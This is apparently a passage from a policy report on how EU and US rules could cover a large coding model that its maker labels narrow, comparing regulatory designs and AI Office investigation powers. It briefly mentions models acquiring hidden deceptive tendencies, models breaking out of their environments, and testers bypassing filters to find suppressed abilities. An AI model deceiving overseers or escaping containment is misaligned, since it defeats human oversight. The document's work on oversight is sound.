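*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes regulating large developers rather than individual models. Its sample wording covers any developer that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The developer might have to report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in any of its models. Nobody would need to decide whether the coding tool was a new model or a version of an old one.

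They cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, as evidence against model thresholds. It outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly used fewer operations than the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. They also doubt that lawmakers can define training compute well enough. A law would have to specify, for example, whether failed training runs count and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. If states answered these questions differently, companies could exploit the differences.

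Rules for companies can also cover dangers that don't come from any one model, such as a poorly guarded algorithm or dozens of small models working together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions because their products change quickly. Medicines, by contrast, change slowly enough for regulators to approve them one at a time.

The domain label could still matter under their sample wording, which counts only research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. The maker of the coding tool might say it was aiming only at software. The word "foreseeable" makes this hard to argue, because a company that trains a model on about 20 trillion tokens of ordinary text can expect it to learn more than programming.

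Whether the rules would cover the coding tool therefore depends mainly on who made it. Training it would cost about $230 million at the Commission's reference rate and $2 an hour for an H100 chip. The rules would cover a large developer that spends billions on research, and its duties would extend to the coding tool, but they would not cover a specialised start-up that spent $600 million in total.

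A large company might try to stay below $1 billion by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to treat related companies as one, for instance in bankruptcy, employment and banking cases. They add that the trick would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

They have no comparable reply for the start-up. They concede that their approach may be inadequate if highly dangerous abilities spread to developers behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for regulating those developers. They also discuss a hybrid that would cover any company that had trained a single model with 10^26 operations. This would include the start-up, but coverage would again depend on compute.

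The US executive branch is considering another company-level design, according to Lawfare. A self-regulatory organisation would write rules that bind all frontier developers, and a company could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Someone would still have to define a frontier developer, so a company that makes only coding tools could argue that it isn't one.

### A threshold for each field

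Lawmakers could also set a separate threshold for each dangerous field, as President Biden's order did for biological data. One technical reason to do so is that, according to CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, training compute correlates strongly with capability "for a given type of AI model". This suggests that the same number of operations may indicate different levels of capability in a protein model and a chatbot.

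A threshold for code might be 10^25 operations. As with the biological threshold, a domain label would then give the company no advantage.

The wording would need care. If the threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on code, the coding tool would escape it, because code makes up 40% of its data. Lawmakers could instead count the operations spent on code:

0.4 × (2 × 10^26) = 8 × 10^25

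This is eight times the threshold, and adding more ordinary text to the training data wouldn't reduce it. Developers would have to record their data mix and decide some borderline cases, such as whether a programming textbook counts as code.

The coding tool is so large that a general threshold of 10^26 would cover it, provided the law didn't also require generality. Field thresholds matter more for smaller specialised models. Among these, coding models are hard to regulate by training compute, because extra computation during use can replace so much of the training. Lawmakers would therefore have to set a low threshold for code or combine the threshold with tests of hacking ability.

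Lawmakers would also have to know which fields are dangerous before the harm occurs. They could let a regulator add fields as evidence accumulates, much as the Commission can adjust the EU's compute thresholds, but a developer in an unlisted field would have no duties under this design until the regulator added that field.

### Purpose and capability tiers in parallel

If regulators apply the AI Act's purpose and capability tiers in parallel, as abeldantas wants, a company can't use its classification under one to avoid duties under the other. For example, a provider that excludes recruitment uses to keep its assistant off the high-risk list still has duties for the general-purpose model inside it. If the provider really narrows the model but sells the product to rank job applicants, the high-risk duties still apply.

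The purpose tier adds no duties for the coding tool, because writing software isn't on the list of high-risk uses. Any duties would have to come from the capability tier, which the company has privately decided doesn't apply. Parallel tiers therefore stop a company from swapping one set of duties for another, but they don't help when a single label appears to remove both.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that purpose rules can burden far more people than model rules do. They cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect access to jobs, banking or other services. On their reading, a company might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm determines who sees the ad.

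That is a good argument against a vague list of uses, but a weaker one against having two tiers. Their other criticism of purpose rules is that users can rarely detect deception or other dangerous tendencies that a model acquired in training. This supports having a second tier, because someone has to check the model itself.

In the EU, the two tiers won't operate together until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. The amendments that delayed those rules also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Because this ban depends on what a system generates, companies have little room to avoid it by labelling a system as built for one domain.

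### Commitments that ignore the label

Companies could promise to test every model above a certain level of capability, whatever they call it and whoever buys it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's policy are already close to such a promise. It would cover the coding tool because of its likely hacking ability, even if the tool could only code.

A company can also withdraw its promise. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the top three AI companies have all weakened or sidestepped safety promises within the past two years. ARI, an American advocacy group, is campaigning for a federal law, so it has an interest in stressing these failures. California's SB 53 partly solves the problem by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but a developer can replace its framework with a weaker one.

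Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if duties under a law or a company's promise begin only when a model shows a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look for one. A company could avoid this by promising to test every new model before release and letting only the safeguards depend on the results.

The table applies the five designs to the coding tool and to a second model that was trained with the same compute, but only on code, and is competent only at coding.

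| Design | Coding tool with broad abilities | Model that can only code |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify and justify | Must file; covered if the Office rejects the claim | Must file; then exempt |
| Company spending above $1 billion | Covered if its maker is large enough | Covered only if its maker also spends that much on general models |
| Threshold for code | Covered | Covered |
| Parallel tiers | Covered if classified correctly | Not covered |
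| Capability commitments | Covered while the company keeps its promise | Covered if its hacking ability is high enough |

The notification duty fits Bengio's argument best because it rewards a developer that narrows its model and exposes one that only relabels it. But a model that can only code may still be excellent at breaking into computers. A threshold for code would cover that danger, but the developer would gain less from removing the model's other abilities.

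### What the AI Office asked for in August 2026

A legal duty deters few companies if nobody checks whether they comply. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described the questions to Euractiv. The Office wanted to know how developers of the most advanced models:

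- protect a model and its hardware, so that neither people nor AI can steal it;
- give outside evaluators access;
- respond to safety advice from outside the company;
- monitor how people use a model after its release.

Virkkunen later added that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their additional duties.

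The Commission asked more than 30 companies, which it didn't name, how they comply with copyright rules. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers that hadn't published a summary of their training data or hadn't answered its informal questions.

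This could help the Office find relabelled models, since a company that considers its model narrow won't publish a summary either. A letter about the missing summary could prompt the maker of the coding tool to explain why it hasn't published one. But the published accounts don't mention any question about how a company classified its models.

The Office also has few people for such work. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calls the Office "significantly underresourced" and cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice". These discussions take fewer resources than formal investigations,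 but they work best with companies that accept that the rules apply to them.

### Can the Office investigate a company that denies being covered?

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned" for the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The article doesn't cover what happens if a company denies that its model is general-purpose.

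On a literal reading, the power applies only to companies that really are providers of general-purpose models. The maker of the coding tool is one, so it would break the law by refusing to answer. But the Commission would have to prove that the model was general-purpose before it could fine the company for refusing, and it may need the documents to do that.

On a broader reading, assessing compliance includes finding out whether the rules apply. Otherwise, any company could block an investigation by denying that the rules covered it. A court might well prefer the broader reading for that reason, but would have to reconcile it with wording that consistently refers to providers of general-purpose models. Even on this reading, the company might have little to hand over, because it would never have drawn up the required documentation.

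The power to test a model has the same limitation. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it received was insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic-risk model. The first ground would suit the coding tool better, because an empty or evasive reply would count as insufficient information. But the company could again argue that the article doesn't apply to its model.

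If the Office overcame that argument, it could examine the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request the parameters, the source code and the same access employees have. Testers could then bypass the product's filter and briefly fine-tune the model to look for suppressed abilities. The Commission can also order urgent temporary measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.

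Industry opposed much of this. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that the Commission should use model access only as a last resort and prefer APIs, to protect trade secrets. It also argued that the Act doesn't allow temporary measures against models. The final regulation kept the deep access and the temporary measures. It does give companies at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft. API access might be enough for an ordinary evaluation, but if every request to the coding tool passed through the filter, testers could mistake the filter's limits for the model's.

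The Office can't easily avoid the dispute by investigating the product instead. It supervises products whose maker also developed the model inside, but this power also generally requires a general-purpose model, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. The main exception is AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Under the Act, the Commission also can't directly interview people or carry out inspections unless it is acting as a market surveillance authority, a body that checks products on sale (Orrick, 2024).

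The Office can still gather evidence without the company's help. Its staff could buy a subscription to the coding tool, look for ways around the filter and estimate the training compute from public information. Employees and business customers could report what they know. The Office can also consult its Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts whose tasks include advising on how to classify general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. If this evidence showed that the model met the indicative criterion, the company would be under pressure to explain why the model should be an exception.

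A company that still refused would be taking a considerable risk. It could challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, but the article on fines published by the European Commission allows the Court to increase it as well as cancel or reduce it.

The Office's current investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic may not settle the question. Constantin reports that, according to lawyers, the Act's research exemption covers model testing. But both companies clearly provide other general-purpose models, so the Office could write to them without first deciding whether the Act covered the incidents. It would not have that basis for writing to a company whose only large model was the coding tool.

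Lawmakers could close this gap by extending Articles 91 and 92 to any developer whose model exceeds a set compute level. The developer would then have to answer questions and give access to the model even if the model was narrow, and the Office could settle the classification by testing it.
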